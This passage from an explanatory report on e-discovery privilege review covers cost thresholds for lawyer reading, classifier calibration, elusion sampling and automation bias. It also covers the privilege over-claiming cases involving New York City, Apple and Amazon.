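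Even with the court order, reading the first group saves about five times what it costs. Without the order, reading the other 6.1 million documents would save more than it cost only if lawyers caught about 90% of the privileged ones, and the contract lawyers in the tests described earlier caught a much smaller share. The reading would also be hard to staff, because one lawyer reading 50 documents an hour would need about 60 years to finish.

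A second piece of software could help with the rest. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a study of automated case screening, describes a process where a cheap model handles the easy cases, a large language model rescores the uncertain ones, and people review only those still uncertain. It also derives the same kind of threshold, dividing the cost of review by the cost of an error. If a language model cost five cents a document, running it on all 6.1 million would cost about $307,000. At $2,000 a leak, catching 1% of the remaining privileged documents would cover that cost, not counting the time lawyers spend checking the documents it flags.

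### What the method saved in tests

*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) tested a fuller version called MINECORE. One classifier estimates the chance that a document is responsive, and another estimates the chance that it is privileged. The system then picks the cheapest of three actions: produce the document, list it on the privilege log, or hold it back as not responsive. Junior reviewers check a document for responsiveness when the check is expected to save more than the $1 it costs, and senior reviewers check for privilege when that is expected to save more than $5.

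Two lawyers and a technical expert each supplied prices based on a real case they knew. The table gives their prices for the two privilege mistakes and the resulting thresholds, which assume that the document is already known to be responsive and that the reviewer makes no mistakes. The first row uses the 2017 illustration.

| Source of prices | Wrongful release | Wrongful withholding | Release unread below | Withhold unread above |
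|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 illustration | $2,000 | $5,000 | 0.25% | 99.9% |
| First expert | $600 | $150 | 0.83% | 96.7% |
| Second expert | $100 | $10 | 5% | 50% |
| Third expert | $1,000 | $1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three experts considered a leak worse, by factors ranging from 4 to 1,000. They had different cases in mind, so they did not necessarily disagree.

At the third expert's prices, no document is worth having a lawyer read. Wrongly withholding a document costs only $1, so it is cheapest to withhold any document with more than about a 0.1% chance of being privileged. Having a lawyer check it would cost five times what the check could save. Even at the first expert's prices, the software should withhold a document with only a 30% chance of being privileged if no lawyer will read it. Oard and colleagues calculate that releasing such a document would cost $180 on average, against $105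 for withholding it.

There was no public collection that lawyers had coded for both responsiveness and privilege, so the researchers used 199,328 Reuters news stories. One news topic stood in for responsive documents and another for privileged ones, in 120 different pairings. These are the median total costs, including both reading and mistakes:

| Prices | MINECORE | Software alone | Lawyers read everything |
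|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | $73,000 | $94,000 | $248,000 |
| Second expert | $24,000 | $24,000 | $248,000 |
| Third expert | $10,000 | $10,000 | $248,000 |

With the first expert's prices, MINECORE was the cheapest method in all 120 pairings. Senior reviewers read between 0.2% and 4% of the stories for privilege. With the second expert's prices, MINECORE was only about 2% cheaper than software alone. With the third's, it was identical to software alone because it sent nothing to a lawyer.

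These results are weak evidence of how much a party would save on privilege review. About $199,000 of the $248,000 cost of reading everything comes from the initial responsiveness check. News topics are a poor stand-in for privilege, which does not depend on a document's subject. The experiment also assumed that reviewers never made mistakes, which favors manual review, and that software cost nothing, which favors automation. It does show that prices matter a great deal, since with the same software and stories, one expert's prices led to thousands of readings and another's led to none.

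### Losses that do not add up

The model adds up losses document by document, as if the thousandth leak did as much harm as the first. This is wrong even in its own example, where the $2,000 loss per leak comes from a 2% chance of a $100,000 settlement, because a party settles a case only once. After 50 leaks, the chance of a settlement is about 64%, so the expected loss is $64,000, but the model gives $100,000. After 28,200 leaks, a settlement is almost certain, but the loss is still $100,000, which does not justify spending $31 million on reading. The example makes sense only if leaks could do $56 million of damage.

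If a few leaks are enough to force a settlement, halving the number may achieve nothing. A team that cut leaks from 28,200 to 14,100 would still almost certainly have to settle. It would have to either find nearly all the privileged documents or accept the loss, and the model cannot represent that choice because it considers one document at a time.

The losses could also have the opposite shape. Oard and colleagues point out that courts expect reasonable care, so they may forgive single errors but punish a high error rate severely. The loss from one more mistake would then depend on how many the team had already made. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2023) built on MINECORE in *Improved risk minimization algorithms for technology-assisted review* and kept its even losses, though they say this is probably a limitation.

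Using an average leak cost causes another problem, because one document can decide a case. Suppose 999 leaks in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $2,000, so the threshold is 0.25% for every document. But a lawyer should read a potential million-dollar document if there is a 0.0005% chance that it is privileged. Oard and colleagues reply that averages are good enough because the model adds up all the costs in the end. That is true of the total, but teams can often tell in advance which documents are dangerous, and then the average is a poor guide to which ones to read. Emails between the general counsel and the board about the lawsuit should have their own cost estimate, which in practice means that a lawyer reads them all.

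Expected loss is also a better guide for a company with hundreds of lawsuits than for a client with one, because the company's good and bad luck will roughly even out, while the single client may lose everything it has at stake. Oard and colleagues suggest reading somewhat past the threshold to allow for surprises. They cite NASA head James Webb, who told President Kennedy that Apollo would cost $20 billion after his engineers had estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. A margin like that is a sensible allowance for wrong estimates, but it is too crude a way to handle a document that could lose the case.

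### Scores that are not probabilities

A threshold of 0.25% is useful only if about one in 400 of the documents that the software rates at 0.25% is privileged. Scores that match the real rates are called calibrated. Oard and colleagues propose having lawyers read a small sample of high-, medium- and low-confidence calls, count the errors, and estimate the error rates at the confidence levels in between. A small sample is not enough at such low rates. Lawyers would have to read about 4,000 documents near the threshold to expect ten privileged ones. Even if they found none, they would have to read about 1,200 to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.25%.

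Correcting the scores can make them worse. Molinari and colleagues tried a standard adjustment for differences in the share of privileged documents between the training set and the rest of the collection. With the first expert's prices and the researchers' best method for choosing training documents, the adjustment raised the average total cost from $19,890 to $33,504. The software had picked the training documents for lawyers to code, so they were not typical of the rest, and the adjustment pushed scores already near zero even lower. E-discovery teams often choose training documents this way, so they should test any correction on a random sample before relying on it.

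A language model's stated confidence is not a reliable way to choose which documents a lawyer must read. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested models that picked out relevant research abstracts and found their stated confidence unreliable, often most so in the models that found nearly all the relevant abstracts. Unreliable scores can also lead people to review more than they need to. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a study of patients' treatment histories, estimates based on the model's own confidence overstated the remaining error. These estimates fell below 5% only after people had reviewed 84% of the patients, although the true error had reached that level 21 percentage points earlier. A calibrated estimate tracked the true error closely. Neither study concerned privilege,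 but there is no obvious reason to expect a model's confidence to be more reliable in privilege review.

Some products do not give a usable score. Cormack and Grossman found that Relativity's aiR for Review, which judges responsiveness, offers only two workable cutoffs and no principled way to choose between them. A team using such a tool can still sample each category, estimate the share of privileged documents in it, and decide whether to read the whole category. But the team may not be able to work out what the software costs to run. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use a subscription includes or what it charges beyond that.

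### Who sets the price

The client usually pays for the reading and suffers most of the harm from a leak, but the lawyer normally decides where the reading stops. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more by reading further. A lawyer on a fixed fee bears the cost of each document she reads, so she has a reason to stop sooner. If she expects a leak to cost her an average of $100 in malpractice risk and lost business, her threshold is 5%, 20 times that of a client who would lose $2,000.

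The client should therefore approve the prices, or at least see them. Oard and colleagues suggest using the model to explain to a client why some documents will be produced unread. That conversation would be more useful than assuring the client that lawyers supervise the software, because the client could object that $2,000 is far too low for a particular group of documents.

Wrongly withholding a document also harms the opponent, but a producing party that considers only its own losses may value that harm at almost nothing. The third expert, for example, priced it at $1. In 2018, Oard and colleagues expected that the two sides would ultimately have to agree on the prices and on how to estimate the chances of error. Agreeing on the price of a wrongful withholding seems reasonable, but it is hard to see why a party should negotiate the price of a leak with the opponent who would benefit from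 it.

### What this means for flag-and-confirm

On cost alone, flag-and-confirm is right only if the software flags every document worth reading. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, ten of the 900 unflagged ones were privileged. If each leak costs $2,000, having lawyers read all 900 would cost $4,500 and could prevent $20,000 of expected loss, so it would be worth doing. If each leak costs $200, reading them could prevent only $2,000 of expected loss, which is less than the reading would cost.

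Having a lawyer confirm the 100 flagged documents would cost $500 and could prevent 60 from being wrongly withheld. That is worthwhile if each wrongly withheld document costs more than about $8. But if each document in a flagged group were 99% likely to be privileged, then at the first expert's prices it would be better to withhold the group unread and spend the lawyer's time on doubtful unflagged documents.

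A team that wants to keep flag-and-confirm can get close to the model's result by lowering the cutoff. If a classifier's scores out of 100 were true probabilities, the cutoff should be 0.25 when a leak costs $2,000, or 2.5 when it costs $200. With either cutoff, a lawyer would read Paul Novak's email about the cracked valve, which scored 27. A team that relies on a keyword list has no cutoff to lower, so it needs a second method to find the unflagged documents worth reading.

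## Confirming the flags and checking what was left unflagged

After a team decides which documents lawyers will read, it has to organize the reading, sample the documents nobody read, and decide whether the production can go out. If done well, this work gives the team a rough estimate of how many privileged documents are about to reach the opponent, rather than only a record that people were involved.

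### From flags to release

The work starts with sorting, because some flags are much more likely to be right than others. Relativity groups the categories in its aiR for Privilege tool by expected precision:

| Expected precision | Categories | Reviewer's task |
|---|---|---|
| High | Wholly Privileged; Privilege Redaction; Attorney Involvement; Related to Legal Matter | Check the software's reasons and correct its draft log entry |
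| Medium | Borderline | Read with the most care, since the answer may depend on outside facts |
| Low | Privileged Individual / No Privileged Content; Legalese / No Privileged Content | Make sure that nothing privileged is there |

Junior reviewers can handle most of the high and low groups. The borderline documents should go to senior lawyers who know the client or can ask it questions. In the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, Ahmadia and colleagues advise teams to set clear rules for escalating difficult documents so that reviewers don't guess. They also report that senior reviewers commonly recheck 5% to 15% of each reviewer's work.

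*Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 paper published by Relativity, describes how more senior lawyers often review documents a second time, usually concentrating on those the first team found responsive or privileged. In privilege review, this mainly catches documents wrongly marked as privileged. A flagged document that a junior reviewer wrongly clears goes to the opponent, so senior lawyers should also reread some of the cleared documents.

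Whenever a lawyer overrides the software, the team should record the document, the category the software assigned, the lawyer's decision and the reason for it. If three reviewers keep clearing emails that involve the same consultant, that consultant's status on the entity list is probably wrong.

A lawyer then reviews a random sample of the unflagged documents. If one turns out to be privileged, Relativity suggests two likely causes. Someone may have marked a lawyer on the document as neutral or privilege breaking, or the software may not have linked all of that lawyer's email addresses. The team then corrects the list and looks for other documents that lawyer sent or received, which can turn up hundreds more.

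A person should also read the documents that the tool failed to process. In a responsiveness test that Keeling and colleagues describe in the same issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, the tool returned errors on 16 of 1,600 documents, and nine of those 16 were responsive.

The responsible lawyer then decides whether to release the unflagged set. She should choose her standard before she sees the sample. Ahmadia and colleagues say a one-page plan can be enough in a simple case. If the sample fails, the team has to fix the cause and then draw a new one. It can't keep drawing until a sample comes back clean, because that could happen by chance. If the set's failure rate is high enough that only 5% of samples would be clean, ten draws have about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean sample.

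### The Arnold & Porter project

According to Arnold & Porter's April 2026 account of an antitrust lawsuit with roughly 500,000 documents, an attorney at the firm spent close to two weeks of focused work determining whether each law firm, lawyer and outside party in the documents was on the client's side or against it. aiR for Privilege could not make its predictions until this was done. Relativity's estimate of two hours covers only a senior lawyer's final confirmation of the entity list, so a team that budgets only those two hours will be badly short of time.

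The firm then checked the results by category, sampling some categories and reading others more fully. The attorney found the categories very useful for deciding what people should read, but made little use of the written rationales.

The firm estimated that it saved about 75% compared with paying contract attorneys to read everything. A team that would otherwise have used a keyword screen would save less, because it would not have read everything. Arnold & Porter also warns that the tool may not save money in the largest matters, where Relativity's per-document fee adds up, or in the smallest, where the preparation costs too much. The firm suggests that a vendor's classifier may be cheaper in some cases, although it would not give rationales. That might be a small loss, since the attorney hardly used them.

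The saving also allows a rough estimate of how many documents the lawyers read. If reading a document cost the same with or without the software, a quarter of the original budget would cover at most 125,000 of the 500,000 documents, and fewer after paying for the software and the two weeks of preparation. If all 500,000 needed a privilege call, the firm probably relied on the software and the samples for at least 375,000 of them.

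The account gives no sample sizes or error rates, so an outsider can't tell how many of those calls were wrong. A law firm has obvious reasons not to publish such figures about a client's lawsuit. Without them, though, the project is good evidence that the workflow can save money but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 unflagged documents and finds nothing privileged. If *p* is the elusion, then:

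chance of a clean sample = (1 − *p*)^1,500

When *p* is 0.2%, the chance of a clean sample is about 5%. If elusion were any higher, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20. This is what we mean when we say with 95% confidence that elusion is no more than 0.2%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the sample size.

Gronvall's keyword list left about 6.2 million documents unflagged, so an elusion rate of 0.2% would mean about 12,400 missed privileged documents. The table shows how the upper limit on elusion falls as reviewers read a larger sample and find no privileged documents, and what each sample costs at $5 per document.

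| Documents read, none privileged | Highest elusion at 95% confidence | Privileged documents that could remain in 6.2 million | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 62,000 | $1,500 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 12,400 | $7,500 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 3,100 | $30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 620 | $150,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. In Gronvall's matter, elusion was about 0.45%, so a lawyer would have expected to find about seven privileged documents in a sample of 1,500. The chance of finding none would have been about one in 900. A sample of this size is therefore quite good at detecting a screen that performs that badly.

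A clean sample of the unflagged documents is more reassuring when lawyers have found many privileged documents among the flagged ones. Gronvall's keywords caught about 508,600 privileged documents. If at most 12,400 more remained unflagged, recall would be at least 97.6%. But if lawyers had confirmed only 20,000 privileged documents in the flagged set, with the same limit of 12,400 missed, recall could be as low as 62%.

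A clean sample of 1,500 can still be enough to justify release. If a leak costs $2,000, the threshold for reading is 0.25%, and the sample indicates that the average is below that. If a leak costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.05% and the team needs a clean sample of 6,000.

The lawyer read about one unflagged document in 4,100, which is not enough to justify telling a client or a judge that humans checked the result. She could accurately say that she read a random sample of 1,500 of the 6.2 million unflagged documents, found none privileged, and can't rule out that up to about 12,400 of the rest are. That figure assumes she recognizes every privileged document she reads. If she catches only 58%, as the contract lawyers did on the difficult TREC messages, the upper limit rises to about 21,400.

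Random samples also often miss small groups of similar documents. If the team left a law firm off its list and 1,000 of that firm's emails are in the unflagged set, a sample of 1,500 has about a 78% chance of containing none of them. The team should also search for likely misses, such as messages from domains that appear in only a few documents or emails sent just after the client learned of the lawsuit. It should keep the documents it finds this way separate from the random sample, because adding them would bias the estimates based on it.

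### Mistakes on the flagged documents

A sample of the unflagged set can't reveal privileged documents that the software flagged and a lawyer then wrongly cleared. The consultant Douglas Forrest makes the same point about responsiveness reviews in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. He cites the Redgrave test, in which a sample of the older classifier's discards contained nothing responsive, which suggested 100% recall. Recall for the full review was only 64%, largely because contract reviewers had wrongly rejected responsive documents that were not among the discards.

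Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit when courts demand stricter tests, but the problem he describes is real. If lawyers confirming the flags in Gronvall's matter had wrongly cleared 5% of the privileged documents, about 25,400 would have reached the opponent, nearly as many as the 28,200 the keywords missed.

A team can catch such mistakes by sampling three groups: documents the software left unflagged, flagged documents that lawyers cleared, and flagged documents that lawyers withheld. The unflagged documents matter most, followed by the cleared ones, which are also about to be produced. Sampling the withheld documents shows how much the team is over-claiming privilege.

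### The 2016 user study

There is little direct evidence on how well lawyers judge privilege with a machine's help. *An AID for Avoiding Inadvertent Disclosure* (Vinjumur, Oard and Axelrod, 2016) reports the closest experiment, and Vinjumur's dissertation gives detailed results. The six participants were two senior attorneys who worked in e-discovery and four law school graduates with varying experience of document review.

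Each reviewer spent 30 minutes on Enron emails without notes and another 30 minutes on emails with automatic notes. The notes listed many people's jobs, shaded the names of those who seemed likely to take part in privileged exchanges, and colored words common in privileged messages. A graph showed when privileged messages were most frequent. The software did not mark emails as privileged or not privileged.

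The researchers used one senior attorney's calls as the answer key and had enough data to score four of the others. All four had significantly higher recall with the notes, and three had significantly lower precision. They averaged about 40 emails in half an hour with the notes and 44 without, a difference that chance could explain. Five of the six participants said the notes about people helped most. One liked hovering over a name instead of looking it up on paper. Another lost faith in the colored words after finding them unhelpful.

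The results are less reliable than they sound. Everyone saw the notes on the same batch of emails and worked without them on a different batch, so differences between the batches may explain part of the change. The senior attorney marked only nine emails as privileged in the batch with notes, so each recall figure for that batch rests on nine emails at most. When the researchers used the other senior attorney's calls as the answer key, recall rose significantly for only one of the four people they scored. Both senior attorneys had seen the notes too, so some of the improved agreement may have come from people reacting to the same shaded names.

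Still, higher recall and lower precision are what one would expect if lawyers claim privilege more readily when software draws their attention to a name. Claiming more readily reduces leaks but increases over-claiming. Vinjumur suggests that paying reviewers by the number of privileged documents they find might have a similar effect.

### Deferring to the software

The software in that study gave only hints. In flag-and-confirm, the lawyer knows that the software has already classified the document, and she may simply accept its answer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Temple Law School's *Why Does My Lawyer Brain Defer to A I?* (2026) quotes a researcher who studied this bias with a business simulation game, in which players kept relying on a support system even after it was clearly malfunctioning.

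*AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, from the University of Minnesota Law School, describes a trial that comes closer to legal work than what those players did. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, the researchers randomly assigned about 100 law students to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the outset or only as a final editor. Some students who started with stronger analyses made them worse by adopting the AI's revisions. A lawyer who forms her own view before looking at the software's, as is commonly advised, may therefore still adopt a worse suggestion. The tasks were more structured than much legal work, though, and practicing lawyers might do better.

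IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports on a study based on interviews with 16 senior leaders at commercial law firms in late 2025. The study warns that dependence on AI is weakening professional judgment, especially among junior lawyers who use it for routine work. The evidence is the leaders' impressions, not measurements, but confirming privilege flags is the kind of routine work the study describes.

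There is also good evidence that AI flags can help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 66 law students checked court filings for defects, with or without an AI tool that flagged problems and quoted the relevant passages. Those with the tool were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Where the work involved a lot of searching, errors fell by up to 53%.

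The quotations probably helped, because a student could check each flag against the filing. A lawyer can do the same when an email plainly asks counsel for advice. But if the software has misunderstood which side a consultant was on, an accurate quotation won't reveal the mistake. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and that reading them may make reviewers rely on the model too much.

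Lawyers who know a case can reject the software's calls. In the study by Keeling and colleagues, two people who had managed the original review examined 380 documents on which the software and the first reviewers disagreed about the issues involved. They sided entirely with the software on 44% and entirely with the reviewers on 33%, and split the rest.

The harm from deferring to the software depends on which documents the lawyer is reading. If she accepts a false flag, she over-claims privilege, which is easier to undo than disclosing a privileged document. If she is sampling the unflagged set and trusts the software's "Not Privileged", she misses the errors she is looking for, and the sample understates how many privileged documents the software missed. The team therefore has most reason to hide the software's answers when a lawyer reads the sample, although Relativity's instructions tell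 her to check the software's reasons there too.

### Green's objection

If people often defer to software, requiring them to approve its decisions could do harm by making bad software look safe. Ben Green makes this argument about government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), based on a survey of 41 policies. He thinks nobody has properly examined the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security, legitimize faulty tools, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. He would make institutional oversight the main safeguard instead of relying on the person who reviews each decision.

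This could happen in privilege review. If a privileged email leaks from the unflagged set, the vendor can blame the law firm by saying that its tool only makes suggestions and lawyers decide. The firm can blame the vendor by pointing to the vendor's recall figure. Yet no lawyer read the email, and the firm may never have tested that figure on its own documents.

A defender of confirmation can reply that it does some good, because a careful lawyer releases the ordinary documents that the software flagged by mistake. The harm from a government agency's decisions also often falls on other people, whereas a producing party is hurt by its own leaks and has a strong reason to prevent them. It has less reason to worry about over-claiming privilege, so Green's concern applies more strongly to over-claiming than to leaks.

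Oversight is also unusually easy to test in privilege review, because a second lawyer can read the same emails and the team can count how often the two lawyers disagree. A firm could adopt something like Green's institutional approach by requiring evidence that human confirmation works before relying on it, and by making one named partner responsible for the whole process, including the unflagged documents.

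The objection seems right about the reassurance people take from the phrase "human in the loop", but it doesn't show that confirmation is useless. EDRM's *Defensible by Design*, an account of a panel of e-discovery practitioners, calls it high-risk to let AI make the primary privilege determination and recommends robust validation, statistical sampling and human oversight. These are sensible measures, provided nobody treats human oversight of flags as a substitute for sampling.

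### When confirmation has become a formality

A supervisor can often find signs of careless confirmation in the review platform's records, but these signs are not proof, because each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer almost never overrides a flag | The software is very precise on these documents | Have another lawyer read some of them without seeing the flags |
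| A reviewer clears every document in a low-precision category | They really are all ordinary | Add some privileged documents to the batch |
| A reviewer spends a few seconds on each document | The emails are short or nearly identical | Look at the time spent on long threads |
| A reviewer never asks a senior lawyer for help | The batch is easy | Give the same batch to someone else |
| A reviewer's reasons repeat the software's wording | The software explained it well | Hide the rationales for a few batches |

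The right override rate depends on the software's precision. If 40% of its flags are correct, a careful reviewer should override about 60%. A reviewer who overrides only 2% is wrongly withholding dozens of every hundred flagged documents. But if precision is 91%, as Relativity reports for its telecom customer, an override rate of 9% is normal. The team therefore has to measure precision on its own documents before it can say what rate is suspicious.

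Time per document is easier to judge. The lawyers in the 2016 study averaged about 41 to 45 seconds per email, including attachments. A reviewer who confirms 720 documents an hour spends five seconds on each. That may be enough for a lunch invitation but not for a long thread with a contract attached. A daily quota will make this worse because a reviewer who stops to look up a name falls behind.

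One remedy is to plant test documents. Senior lawyers choose documents from the case, all with a privilege status they have already agreed on, and put them in the queue with the wrong prediction. Some should be ordinary documents marked as privileged. Others should be privileged documents marked as not privileged, in categories where reviewers are used to clearing everything. The team needs a separate list of the planted documents so that it can restore the correct calls before production and avoid disclosing a privileged document.

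The test needs enough documents to rule out a high error rate. By the rule of three, a reviewer who gets all 30 test documents right could still misjudge up to 10% of similar documents. With 300, the limit would be 1%, but senior lawyers may not have time to prepare that many.

In a blind second review, which needs no planted documents, another lawyer reads a sample without seeing the software's prediction, its rationale or the first reviewer's call. If every document in her queue is a flagged one, she can guess the software's prediction even with the labels hidden, so the team should mix flagged and unflagged documents in the same batch.

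Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which the lawyer sees the earlier classification, reconsiders the documents on which she disagreed with it, and logs any changes. This lets her correct oversights, but in light of the Minnesota trial, she might also abandon a correct answer. A senior lawyer should therefore read the documents on which she changed her mind. If most of the changes toward the software's answer are wrong, the team should keep her original calls.

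Planted documents can also improve the estimate from the unflagged sample, because they show how often the lawyer reading it misses privileged documents. If she catches 24 of 30 planted documents, or 80%, and finds no other privileged documents in a sample of 1,500, the upper bound on elusion would be about 0.25% instead of 0.2%. In 6.2 million documents, that raises the number of privileged ones that could remain from 12,400 to about 15,500.

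## Withholding documents: the signed claim, the privilege log and over-claiming

A flag is a prediction that a document may be privileged. When a lawyer confirms the flag, her side tells the court and the opposing party that the law entitles it to withhold the document. Software tuned to miss few privileged documents also flags many that aren't, so a party that withheld everything its software flagged would make many false claims.

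### What the claim requires

Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that withholds a document as privileged must expressly claim the privilege. It must also describe the document well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the privileged content. The party claiming privilege bears the burden of proof, as Magistrate Judge Parker explained in *Winfield et al v. City Of New York* (2018). If the other side challenges a claim, the judge usually reads the document in private and decides.

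The federal rules don't require a privilege log, but Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that parties still mostly use one to comply with them. A traditional log has a row for each document, with its date, author, recipients and a short description. Some courts accept less. The federal trial court in Manhattan, for example, presumes that a party may describe documents by group if it claims privilege over all of them on the same basis.

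A lawyer also has to sign the objection. Under Rule 26(g), her signature certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, information and belief "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the objection has a basis in law and no improper purpose, such as delay. In an earlier opinion in *Winfield et al v. City Of New York*, Parker (2017) also read the rule as covering whether the production is complete and correct. If a lawyer signs in violation of the rule without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction.

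The rule requires an inquiry but does not mention reading. In a large case, the lawyer who signs can't have read every withheld document, so she relies on reviewers. It is less clear whether some person must have read each one. Federal courts in the western states require parties to make privilege claims document by document and reject blanket claims. Software that assesses each document separately arguably meets that requirement.

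The harder problem is whether the signing lawyer can reasonably believe her claims. If she withholds every document flagged by a screen with 20% precision, she knows as she signs that about four in five of her claims are wrong. If lawyers had sampled one category of flagged documents and found 99% of it privileged, she could reasonably believe any one of the claims in that category. The text of the rule seems to allow her to sign on that basis, especially if she tells the other side what she has done, but none of the orders described here decides the point.

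The rule also limits how a party can use the expected-cost model. Under one expert's cost figures in the MINECORE study, withholding a document was the cheapest choice even when it had only about a 0.1% chance of being privileged. A lawyer could not honestly sign a privilege claim that she thought had so little chance of being right, even if a wrong claim would cost her client very little.

### If every flag became a claim

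A precision of 20% is realistic, since the keyword list in Gronvall's study achieved about the same. If the party had withheld everything the list flagged, it would have wrongly withheld about 1.99 million documents, or nearly a quarter of the collection's non-privileged documents. Four out of five entries in its privilege log would have described non-privileged documents.

An opponent could expose this with a small sample. If a judge read 20 documents chosen at random from that log, she would find, on average, 16 wrongly withheld. Even at 91% precision, the figure Relativity reports for its telecom customer, a sample of 20 would have about an 85% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.91²⁰). A judge would probably forgive one or two mistakes, but 16 would give her good reason to doubt every other claim in the log, including the sound ones.

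### Planning the log

Since December 1, 2025, parties in federal cases have had to discuss at the start of discovery how they will make and describe their privilege claims. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* also lets the judge include the "timing and method" for making and describing those claims in the scheduling order. The changes apply to new cases and, where just and practicable, to cases already under way.

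The official note on the amendments recommends "rolling" production, in which a party hands over documents in batches and describes what it has withheld as it goes. *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (Berman, 2026) quotes the note's reasoning that disputes will then surface early enough to be settled or taken to the judge. Berman also warns that an "ESI protocol", the agreement many parties make on handling electronic documents, may not cover everything a discovery plan must.

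The amendments don't mention software, but "method" seems broad enough to include it. A party that wants to withhold a category of flagged documents without reading them could propose this at the outset, along with a sample size and an acceptable error rate. The opponent could then object before the log grew to tens of thousands of entries. Batches also suit software, because if the lawyers find in the first few thousand documents that a consultant was given the wrong status, they can correct the entity list before the next batch.

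### Winfield, Apple and Amazon

In *Winfield*, three Black New Yorkers challenged a city policy that reserved half the apartments in some affordable-housing lotteries for people who already lived in the district. They complained that the city was withholding too many documents, and Parker had them choose 80 from its privilege log for a second look. The city dropped its privilege claim on 51 of them, or 64% (one passage of the 2017 opinion gives 59). It still withheld 15 of the 51, now claiming they were not responsive. Parker read those 15 and found that nearly all were responsive to some degree, though most were only marginally relevant. In February 2018, Parker ordered the city to produce eight documents and redacted copies of four others.

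The 64% is not an error rate for the whole log, which later listed about 3,300 documents. The plaintiffs presumably chose claims that looked weak. The city had also withheld the 80 documents under the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal government discussions, and admitted it had been unsure what that privilege covered.

Apple's privilege claims arose in its long dispute with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. A court had ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. When Epic complained that Apple was evading the order, the judge demanded all of Apple's documents on how it had decided to comply. Apple produced 95,000 documents and withheld 57,000, or 37.5% of the total, according to court records reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. MLex's *Apple's privilege claims over documents in Epic Games' dispute overruled* (2024) reports that a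 magistrate judge then rejected several of the claims. Apple eventually lost or withdrew most of its claims, as Judge Smith (2025) recounted for the federal appeals court in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*.

On appeal, Apple discussed only two documents in detail, both presentations about how to respond to the injunction. It argued that a court order had prompted them and pointed to slides that showed or summarized the injunction. Smith answered that being prompted by a court order is not enough, because a communication is privileged only if its main purpose is to get or give legal advice. Most of the slides analyzed how different ways of complying would affect Apple's revenue. Courts disagree about whether legal advice must be *the* primary purpose or only *a* primary purpose, but Smith didn't need to choose because Apple's claim failed under either test. In May 2026, Apple (2026) asked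 the Supreme Court to hear the case, on questions about contempt and the reach of injunctions, not privilege.

Software is likely to flag presentations like these. Relativity's aiR for Privilege, for example, would probably put them in "Related to Legal Matter", one of its high-precision categories. A team that withheld everything in that category without reading it could easily repeat Apple's mistake. The presentations also contained some privileged passages, which Apple was able to redact, but a flag on a whole document doesn't show which slides a party has to hand over.

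The most extreme figures come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s lawsuit accusing Amazon of signing customers up for Prime without their clear consent. *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), a July 10 order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes the dispute over Amazon's privilege claims. In 2022, during the investigation before the lawsuit, one of Amazon's in-house lawyers certified under penalty of perjury that the company's privilege logs gave the basis for withholding documents. The FTC questioned the claims in January and April 2024. Amazon's outside lawyer replied that the company had done a "thorough pre-production review" and that the agency misunderstood how in-house lawyers give advice. About a year later, Amazon checked again, withdrew its claims on 91% of the log and produced 69,909 documents, some after discovery had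 closed.

Several of the documents showed how the claims had arisen. One employee who was not a lawyer told another to mark anything about accidental sign-ups "P&C", which presumably meant privileged and confidential. He said the practice mostly meant adding lawyers to email threads. In another email, an executive shared a news article about the FTC's investigation and told colleagues to be diligent about marking documents. Amazon's log described that email as discussing or relating to legal advice, but the email contained none.

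Judge Chun (2025), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, gave the FTC 90 more days of discovery and its legal fees and costs for the extra work. He also barred Amazon from using, without his permission, documents it produced after March 19 to support its own case. In July he added a formal reprimand, finding Amazon's conduct "tantamount to bad faith". Amazon had argued that business and legal advice are especially hard to tell apart, but had not explained any of the difficult calls it said it had to make.

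The new planning rules might have brought some of this out sooner, though early discussion helps only if the withholding party is willing to reconsider its claims. The FTC received most of the log entries only in August 2024, more than a year after it sued. It had raised its concerns months before then, and Amazon's lawyers defended the claims.

### What the human errors mean for confirmation

People made or defended all these claims. Keyword hits may have led reviewers to many of the documents, but none of the judges blamed software for the privilege calls. This is a problem for the usual argument for flag-and-confirm, because preventing over-claiming is supposed to be the main strength of human confirmation.

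The table compares these logs with two lists described earlier.

| List of supposedly privileged documents | Share that held up | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword flags in Gronvall's study | 20% | Attorneys who reviewed the whole collection |
| Amazon's privilege log | 9% | Amazon, after the FTC complained |
| 80 documents from New York City's log | 34% | The city, after the plaintiffs complained |
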